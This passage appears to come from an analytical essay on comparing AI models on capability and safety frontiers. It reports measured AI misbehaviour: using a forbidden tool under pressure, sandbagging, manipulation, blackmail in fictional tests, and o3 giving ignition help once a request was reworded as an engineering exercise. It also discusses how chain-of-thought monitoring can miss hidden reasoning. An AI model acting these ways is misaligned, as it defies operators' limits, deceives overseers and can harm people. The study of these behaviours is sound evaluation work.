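The vertical positions also depend on how much pressure the test applies. Without pressure messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 would appear at almost the same height on the plot, since they used the forbidden tool in 3.7% and 3.6% of scenarios. Under full pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash used it in 77.8% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4 in 12.2%. Among the 12 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from the third-lowest share to the second-highest.

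The names of the tools also affected the scores. When the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's propensity score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the instructions still warned against using it. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.6%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 62 points to 19.

### A different frontier for each safety dimension

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSight*, scored 14 models on nine dimensions of what they call frontier risk, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. Four models on four of those dimensions show how little the results agree. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by underperforming on purpose, MASK tests honesty, and WMDP covers knowledge useful for weapons:

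| Model | Manipulation | Sandbagging | MASK | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.3 | 79.6 | 42.7 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.2 | 86.4 | 41.3 | 54.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.4 | 80.9 | 75.2 | 55.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.1 | 69.3 | 63.9 | 93.2 |

Each of these models scores highest of the 14 on one of the four dimensions. DeepSeek-R1, the best on sandbagging, is the worst of the 14 on WMDP. Kimi-K2-Thinking has the best average over all nine dimensions and ties for the worst score on manipulation.

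The frontier therefore depends on which safety dimension is plotted against capability. A model with an outright safety lead is always on the frontier, so the four dimensions in the table would put four different models at the safe end. The rest of the frontier can change too. If Kimi-K2-Thinking is more capable than GPT-4o, it dominates GPT-4o on a plot with WMDP, but neither model dominates the other on a plot with manipulation.

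Zhang and colleagues write that no model ranks first on more than two dimensions, which is true only if ties are excluded. If ties count, GPT-4o is first on four dimensions and DeepSeek-R1 on three. One of those ties is between five models on the Reasoning Under Pressure test. All scores on that test are multiples of 1/32, so each of the five probably got 31 of 32 items right, and a single item could have separated them.

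Plotting all nine dimensions together would not help much. Even without a capability score, only two of the 14 models are dominated, Gemma-3-27B-IT by GPT-4o and InternLM3-8B by Llama-3.3-70B. The other 12 are all on the nine-score frontier. Averaging the scores does rank the models, but two dimensions have mean scores of 95% or more and add little to the ranking, while the mean for manipulation is 18.8%. For a buyer who cares about manipulation, that score alone is more useful than the average.

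### What a small panel can suggest

A correlation across released models can be wrong because the study includes too few models. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models on AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity, the share of safe sessions that a model correctly labels as safe. The rank correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two kinds of safety, but it was +0.02 with 18 models.

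In a quarter of random groups of seven models drawn from the 18, the two scores had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. That is about how often seven models would produce such a correlation if the scores were unrelated. A correlation of at least 0.64, of either sign, would turn up about one time in seven.

The larger panel doesn't establish that the two scores are unrelated, either. Leaving out one developer at a time gives correlations from −0.22 to +0.39 among the remaining models.

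Another example is the correlation between capability and misalignment safety (avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios), which weakened from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40. The 19 added models were newer, but the weaker correlation does not by itself show that the relationship changed over time or that newer models behave more safely.

The data are too imprecise to support that reading. The 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09 for the original panel and from −0.54 to +0.22 for the larger one. The interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78. The 40 models also include the original 21, so the second correlation is not an independent check on the first. The newer models came in two batches with different results, +0.54 for the first six and +0.01 for the next 13.

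Before collecting the second batch, Wang and colleagues wrote down a prediction that the larger panel would show a correlation between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate fell in the predicted range, but the interval included −0.44. They also checked whether a change in the mix of developers could explain the weaker correlation. Groups of 21 models drawn from the larger panel with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17, so the mix alone doesn't explain it.

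These panels include too few models to reliably detect correlations of the size people look for. If the true correlation is 0.4, a study of 18 models has roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 47 models, or more if models from the same developer resemble one another.

### Developer, release date and training recipe

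Released models that differ in capability usually also differ in who built them, when, and how, so a correlation between their capability and safety scores doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Including more models makes the correlation more precise but doesn't solve this problem.

The trend line across the table's 18 models is almost flat, but OpenAI's and Meta's models follow opposite patterns. Among OpenAI's six models, the safety score rises with every increase in GPQA accuracy, from GPT-4o-mini (40.2% accuracy, 0.31 safety) to o3-mini (77.2%, 0.77). Among Meta's three models, the safety score falls with every increase in accuracy, from Llama-3.1-8B (30.4%, 0.89) to Llama-3.3-70B (50.0%, 0.39). Extrapolating from the overall trend would suggest almost no change in safety for either company's next model, but neither company's own models support that prediction.

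Wang and colleagues found the same disagreement on two other safety measures in their larger panel. These are the rank correlations with capability within each developer that had at least four models:

| Developer | Jailbreak safety | Misalignment safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
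| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

The weighted averages are close to zero, −0.14 for misalignment safety and +0.26 for jailbreak safety, but hardly any developer's figure is close to the average. The individual figures are rough. With four models, a perfect ordering in one direction or the other occurs by chance one time in 12, so Mistral's −1.00 is weak evidence about Mistral. Overall, the table does not support a single relationship that holds for every developer.

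A matched comparison of models with about equal capability removes one of the differences between them. Wang and colleagues found three models with nearly the same combined GPQA and MMLU score but very different misalignment safety scores: 0.99 for o3-mini, 0.70 for Grok-4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. Capability, as those exams measure it, can't explain gaps that large. But the models come from three companies and differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

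Even two models from one developer can be hard to compare. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same number of parameters and similar GPQA accuracies (46.7% and 50.0%), but their AgentHarm safety scores are 0.78 and 0.39. Meta may have weakened the later model's refusals. It may also have made the model better at using tools, so that it completes harmful tasks that the earlier one failed. Either change would lower the AgentHarm safety score, but the second would improve a skill that GPQA doesn't measure without making the model less cautious.

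Release date similarly complicates the comparison in *DeepSight*. Reasoning models scored 11.6% on average for resisting manipulation, and other models about 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets models build deeper deceptions. They also show that scores fell over time, from 32–33% for three models released between May 2024 and January 2025 to mostly 1–5% for models from the middle and end of 2025. Reasoning training spread during the same months, so both patterns may reflect the same change. The plot could also look the same if companies changed their safety data in 2025 or spent less effort on manipulation.

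GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, both from December 2025, further complicate the comparison because they scored 23.3% and 27.8%, well above most other models of that year. Zhang and colleagues suggest that leading laboratories may have added safety measures aimed at manipulation, but did not test this. Running one model on the same manipulation prompts with reasoning on and off would separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of developer and date.

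## Cases in which the plot changed the conclusion

Wang and colleagues first saw an apparent trade-off among seven models, but it disappeared when more models were tested. In another case, a trend line showed that most "robust" image classifiers were just more accurate in general. Plots of two scores have also changed conclusions about fairness in predictions, agent design, safety training and the monitoring of a model's reasoning.

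Of these four cases, only the monitoring case measured general capability. The safety training case compared safety with helpfulness on sensitive requests. The other two are analogies, since one concerns fairness and accuracy and the other accuracy and cost. In some cases, the frontier mattered less than giving the older method a fair test.

### Fairness and accuracy

A lender can use a model to score how likely each applicant is to repay, and approve everyone above a threshold. Such a model usually makes more mistakes about some groups than others. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and two colleagues proposed a simple remedy called postprocessing, which leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold, chosen so that the groups have equal error rates. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it by altering the training data or adding a fairness constraint to the training. Many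 researchers came to assume that postprocessing gave up more accuracy than necessary.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this assumption and found no method that beat postprocessing. They measured unfairness with two rates, which in the lending example are the share of good borrowers and the share of bad borrowers that the model approves. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups on either rate, so a gap of 0 means equal error rates across groups.

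They found two common errors in earlier comparisons. Different methods often used different underlying models, so a new method could win just because its underlying model was better. Researchers also usually ran postprocessing at a gap of exactly 0, because popular software lacked an option for anything looser, while the new methods left some gap. This invented example shows the second error:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
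|---|---|---|
| A, thresholds chosen for accuracy alone | 82% | 0.30 |
| A, thresholds chosen for equal error rates | 77% | 0.00 |
| B, trained with a fairness constraint | 78% | 0.10 |

B's developers could report that their method is one point more accurate than postprocessing. But B is less fair than the postprocessed version of A, so neither dominates the other.

Cruz and Hardt make such models comparable by undoing the constraint, which they call unprocessing. For A and B, the comparison has five steps:

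1. Keep B's risk scores but discard its decisions.
2. Choose the threshold for each group that makes B as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. Suppose B now reaches 80% accuracy with a gap of 0.28.
3. Compare A and B on accuracy alone, since neither has a constraint any more. A leads by 82% to 80%, so its risk scores seem to be better.
4. Choose A's thresholds again, this time for the highest accuracy at a gap of at most 0.10. Suppose this gives 80%.
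5. Compare this version of A with the original B. Both have a gap of 0.10, and A is two points more accurate, so A dominates B.

The last step is necessary because A could have lost more accuracy than B as the permitted gap shrank, so its lead without a constraint doesn't guarantee a lead with one.

The full study combined four ordinary kinds of model, such as neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees, with five fairness methods. This gave 20 combinations, counting the ordinary models on their own. Cruz and Hardt trained each combination 50 times with randomly chosen settings in each of 11 scenarios, which made 1,000 models per scenario and 11,000 in total. Ten scenarios used American census data to predict outcomes such as income, employment or commuting time, and the other used a medical survey.

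In each scenario, they undid the constraint on all 1,000 models and picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. They then calculated that model's best thresholds for each permitted gap, from 0 upwards in steps of 0.01, which gave them a frontier from one model. On separate test data, this frontier matched or dominated all 1,000 original models, within 95% confidence intervals, in every scenario.

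The setup favored the rival methods, since each combination had 50 chances to produce a good result, while the postprocessing curve came from a single model. The test data were separate, so a model chosen for a lucky validation score would not keep that advantage.

In three of the five census tasks with four racial groups, however, the most accurate underlying model had been trained with a fairness method. Undoing the fairness constraint showed that the method had produced better risk scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that one possible reason is the extra computing, since some fairness methods use at least ten times as much as ordinary training.

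The number of groups also affects how much a comparison can show. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with two. On two other tasks with two groups, the gap was below 0.01 before anyone applied a constraint, so a fairness method would have almost no gap to reduce.

In this case, the conclusion changed mostly because the baseline was fairer. After undoing the constraints, Cruz and Hardt could pick the best model by accuracy alone. They still needed the frontier to show that this model matched or beat the others at every permitted gap. Without that curve, postprocessing would have remained a single point at a gap of 0, which couldn't be compared with most of the other methods.

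### Where the fairness result might not hold

Earlier theory gives a reason for the result. If a model's risk scores are nearly as good as the available information allows, adjusting its thresholds is nearly the best way to equalise error rates. Cruz and Hardt think gradient-boosted trees probably come this close on tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as a census). They did not test images or text, where models may be further from the best possible scores. Other researchers have constructed artificial examples in which this kind of postprocessing is not optimal.

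The result also covers only methods with usable open-source code, which many published methods lack. The medical survey is weaker evidence than the census tasks because it has about 49,000 records, while each census task has at least 600,000. Its confidence intervals are wide, so a competing method could have been somewhat better without the difference being detectable.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) consider every possible rule for turning a person's features into a yes or a no, and prove which rules are on the frontier of fairness and benefit to the decision-maker. For a broad class of fairness scores, these rules are always group-specific thresholds on the person's probability of success. The location of the frontier depends on the population, the fairness score and the value of each outcome, but not on whether developers intervene before, during or after training.

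This helps explain why more complicated methods failed to beat postprocessing. If the best possible rules are thresholds, a complicated method can at most find the same thresholds in a different way. Wilms and Heitz describe a method that does this during training, without access to each person's group.

The theorem doesn't prove Cruz and Hardt's result, though. Wilms and Heitz's fairness scores compare one average per group, such as the share of good borrowers approved, while Cruz and Hardt's gap combines two rates. Making both rates exactly equal can require deciding some cases at random, but the theorem's rules never involve chance. Developers also have to estimate the probabilities, and a method that estimates them better can still perform better.

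Wilms and Heitz also found that some of the optimal thresholds are upper limits. Suppose 95% of approved borrowers repay in one group and 90% in another, and the lender wants the two rates to be equal. The lender could close the gap by rejecting the safest applicants in the first group. With some fairness scores, such rules are on the frontier, and an analyst who considered only minimum thresholds would draw the frontier too low. But few people would call it fair to reject someone for being too likely to repay, so being on the frontier does not justify the rule.

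Unprocessing has no simple equivalent for most safety training. An operator can loosen a filter's threshold again, but refusal training changes the model's weights, and adjusting a threshold can't restore them. Researchers can avoid comparing different underlying models by applying every method to the same one, as Ma and colleagues did when they tested SafeRI.

### Agents that cost more without scoring higher

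Leaderboards for AI agents often ranked them by accuracy alone, which made elaborate designs look worthwhile. An elaborate agent might call a language model many times to plan, criticise and repair its own work. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) compared such agents with much simpler baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and plotted accuracy against the cost of the model calls.

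The simple baselines matched the complex agents. One baseline, "warming", has GPT-4 retry after each failure with slightly more randomness. Averaged over five runs, it solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45, or about 1.5 cents per problem. The reported range was 92.1% to 93.9%, or about three problems, so small differences between agents at this level mean little.

The fairer baseline alone refuted the claim that elaborate designs caused the high accuracy, because letting the model try again did as well. Plotting cost added the practical conclusion that a simple baseline dominates any agent that costs more and is no more accurate.

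These results are from July 2024 and concern short programming problems. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (October 2025) covers more kinds of task and again finds that higher spending often brings little gain in accuracy. One agent cost $1,577 to run, nine times as much as another, but their accuracies differed by only two percentage points. On average, fewer than a third of the tested models were on a benchmark's accuracy-cost frontier.

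That last figure is less striking than it seems, because with nine or more models, two unrelated scores would also put fewer than a third of them on the frontier on average. The leaderboard also draws its frontier as a convex hull, which excludes any model that falls short of a straight line between two others, even if no single model beats it on both cost and accuracy. This is reasonable for costs, which average out when an operator splits tasks between two agents. The ninefold difference in cost is better evidence that accuracy alone is a poor guide.

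On the leaderboard, general-purpose scaffolds (the software around a model that turns it into an agent) cost less than specialised ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but they were also substantially less accurate. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show that simpler agents are always as good. A buyer choosing between the two kinds usually has to trade accuracy against cost.

Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when accuracy was plotted against token use, but in only one when it was plotted against dollar cost. A developer could therefore describe the same model as efficient or inefficient by choosing a different horizontal axis.

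### Safety training that looks beyond refusal

OpenAI trained models such as o3 to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse. This worked well for openly malicious requests but depended too much on wording. In one example, o3 refused a blunt request for instructions on igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance, but gave detailed help when the same question was worded like an engineering exercise.

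With this kind of training, developers seemed to face a choice between refusing many legitimate questions and giving out dangerous details. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, found that much of this trade-off was avoidable. Their method judges the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, each answer earns:

reward = helpfulness × safety

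Both scores run from 0 to 1. A clearly dangerous answer has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A safe answer that offers general information or a harmless alternative earns more than a bare refusal.

The OpenAI team made two comparisons. In the controlled one, two versions of a model similar to o4-mini differed only in their safety training. The other comparison was between two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in architecture, data and overall capability. Human reviewers compared the answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

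| Model | Share of answers judged safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

In the remaining comparisons, reviewers considered the two answers equally helpful. On these averages, safe-completion training dominates refusal training in both pairs. Yuan and colleagues say the two models in the controlled pair match on safety, so the cautious reading is that the new training made the model more helpful and about equally safe.

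The result is less clear within individual categories. In a larger test, a grading model scored answers to about 9,000 prompts from real use of ChatGPT. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous prompts but slightly less safe on openly malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues say the additional failures are probably less severe. If so, the new training improved the average with a small trade-off in one category.

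In the controlled pair, the largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where the score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 and safety education 2, so a model can gain a point by explaining a danger instead of just declining. That may be a real improvement, but it doesn't mean the model completes more of the user's task. The gains were small on harmless and ambiguous prompts, where legitimate users have the most to gain.

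The grading model's helpfulness score also leaves out unsafe answers, and this can distort the score. Suppose a model gives 60 safe answers rated 3, 20 bare refusals rated 1 and 20 unsafe answers. Its average helpfulness is 2.5. If ten of the refusals became unsafe answers, the average would rise to 2.71, even though no answer had improved. A small loss of safety can't explain a gain of more than one point, but it could explain part of a small gain. The human reviewers' comparisons don't have this problem, because they include unsafe answers.

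Measuring helpfulness alongside safety changed the conclusion here, because the refusal rate alone would not have shown the improvement. The experiment did not estimate a frontier, because it tested each training method at only one setting. Better-tuned refusal training might have come closer. But the controlled pair had the same amount of safety training, so a difference in the amount of training doesn't explain the result.

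Yuan and colleagues also measured the severity of failures, which an ordinary safety score omits. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. The controlled pair differed in the same direction, so the training probably contributed. But none of these tests measured general capability, so they can't show whether safe-completion training has an alignment tax in areas such as mathematics or programming.

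### Easier monitoring at equal capability

A second model can monitor a reasoning model by reading its written working, or *chain of thought*, for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this monitor can infer what the first model did, such as whether it cheated on a test. The score multiplies the share of cheating the monitor catches by the share of honest work it clears, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.

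OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason for longer. Using a smaller model can also help, because a larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of its thinking can happen where the monitor can't read it. An operator who looks only at reasoning length might conclude that the best approach is to keep the same model and let it reason more, and overlook the option of changing the model's size.

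To separate the effects of size and reasoning length, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. OpenAI ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted its monitorability against its average pass rate on GPQA, a mathematics competition and a set of programming problems. This gave a curve for each model, so OpenAI could compare models of different sizes at equal capability.

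*Monitoring Monitorability*, the ICML 2026 version of the study, reports that a smaller model that reasons more can be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasons less, but the smaller model needs more compute to answer.

OpenAI calls this disadvantage the *monitorability tax*, but uses the term for both extra computing and lost capability. An invented example shows how the two are related:

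| Option | Capability | Monitorability | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, short reasoning | 60 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Large model, long reasoning | 64 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 60 | 0.75 | 3 |

An operator who switches from the large model with short reasoning to the small model keeps the same capability but uses two more units of compute, so the tax is two units. If the large model used those two units for longer reasoning, it would have four points more capability than the small model, so the tax at equal compute is four points. OpenAI describes the actual loss of capability at equal compute as small.

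On capability and monitorability alone, the small model dominates the large model with short reasoning. If the amount of computing counts as a third score, none of the three options dominates another. The study therefore shows that operators can gain monitorability by using more computing, not that everyone should use smaller models. The extra computing may be worthwhile when undetected misbehaviour would do serious harm.

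The conclusion in this case depended on comparing the models at matched capability, which required a curve for each model. If OpenAI had tested each size at only one level of effort, the models would have differed in capability, and it would have been hard to separate the effect of size from that of longer reasoning. However, the plotted points are interpolated between the effort levels OpenAI tested, so the matches are estimates.

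OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well, perhaps because of random variation in training. The capability tests were also similar to the training tasks, so the tax might differ on unfamiliar work. OpenAI didn't consider the time users spend waiting for a longer answer.

A newer model can be harder to monitor than an older one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the difference in standard tests to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omit the evidence a monitor needs.

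When OpenAI compared the two models at equal reasoning length, the difference largely disappeared for longer chains of thought in three of the test environments. In two others, Astra remained harder to monitor. These comparisons control for reasoning length but not capability, so they can't show whether Astra is less monitorable than an equally capable model would normally be.

The same system card includes a "Safety Pareto chart", which plots how safely models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both scores, so it dominates GPT-5.6 Sol on that chart. But Sol scores higher on chain-of-thought monitorability, so neither model dominates the other when that is added as a third score.
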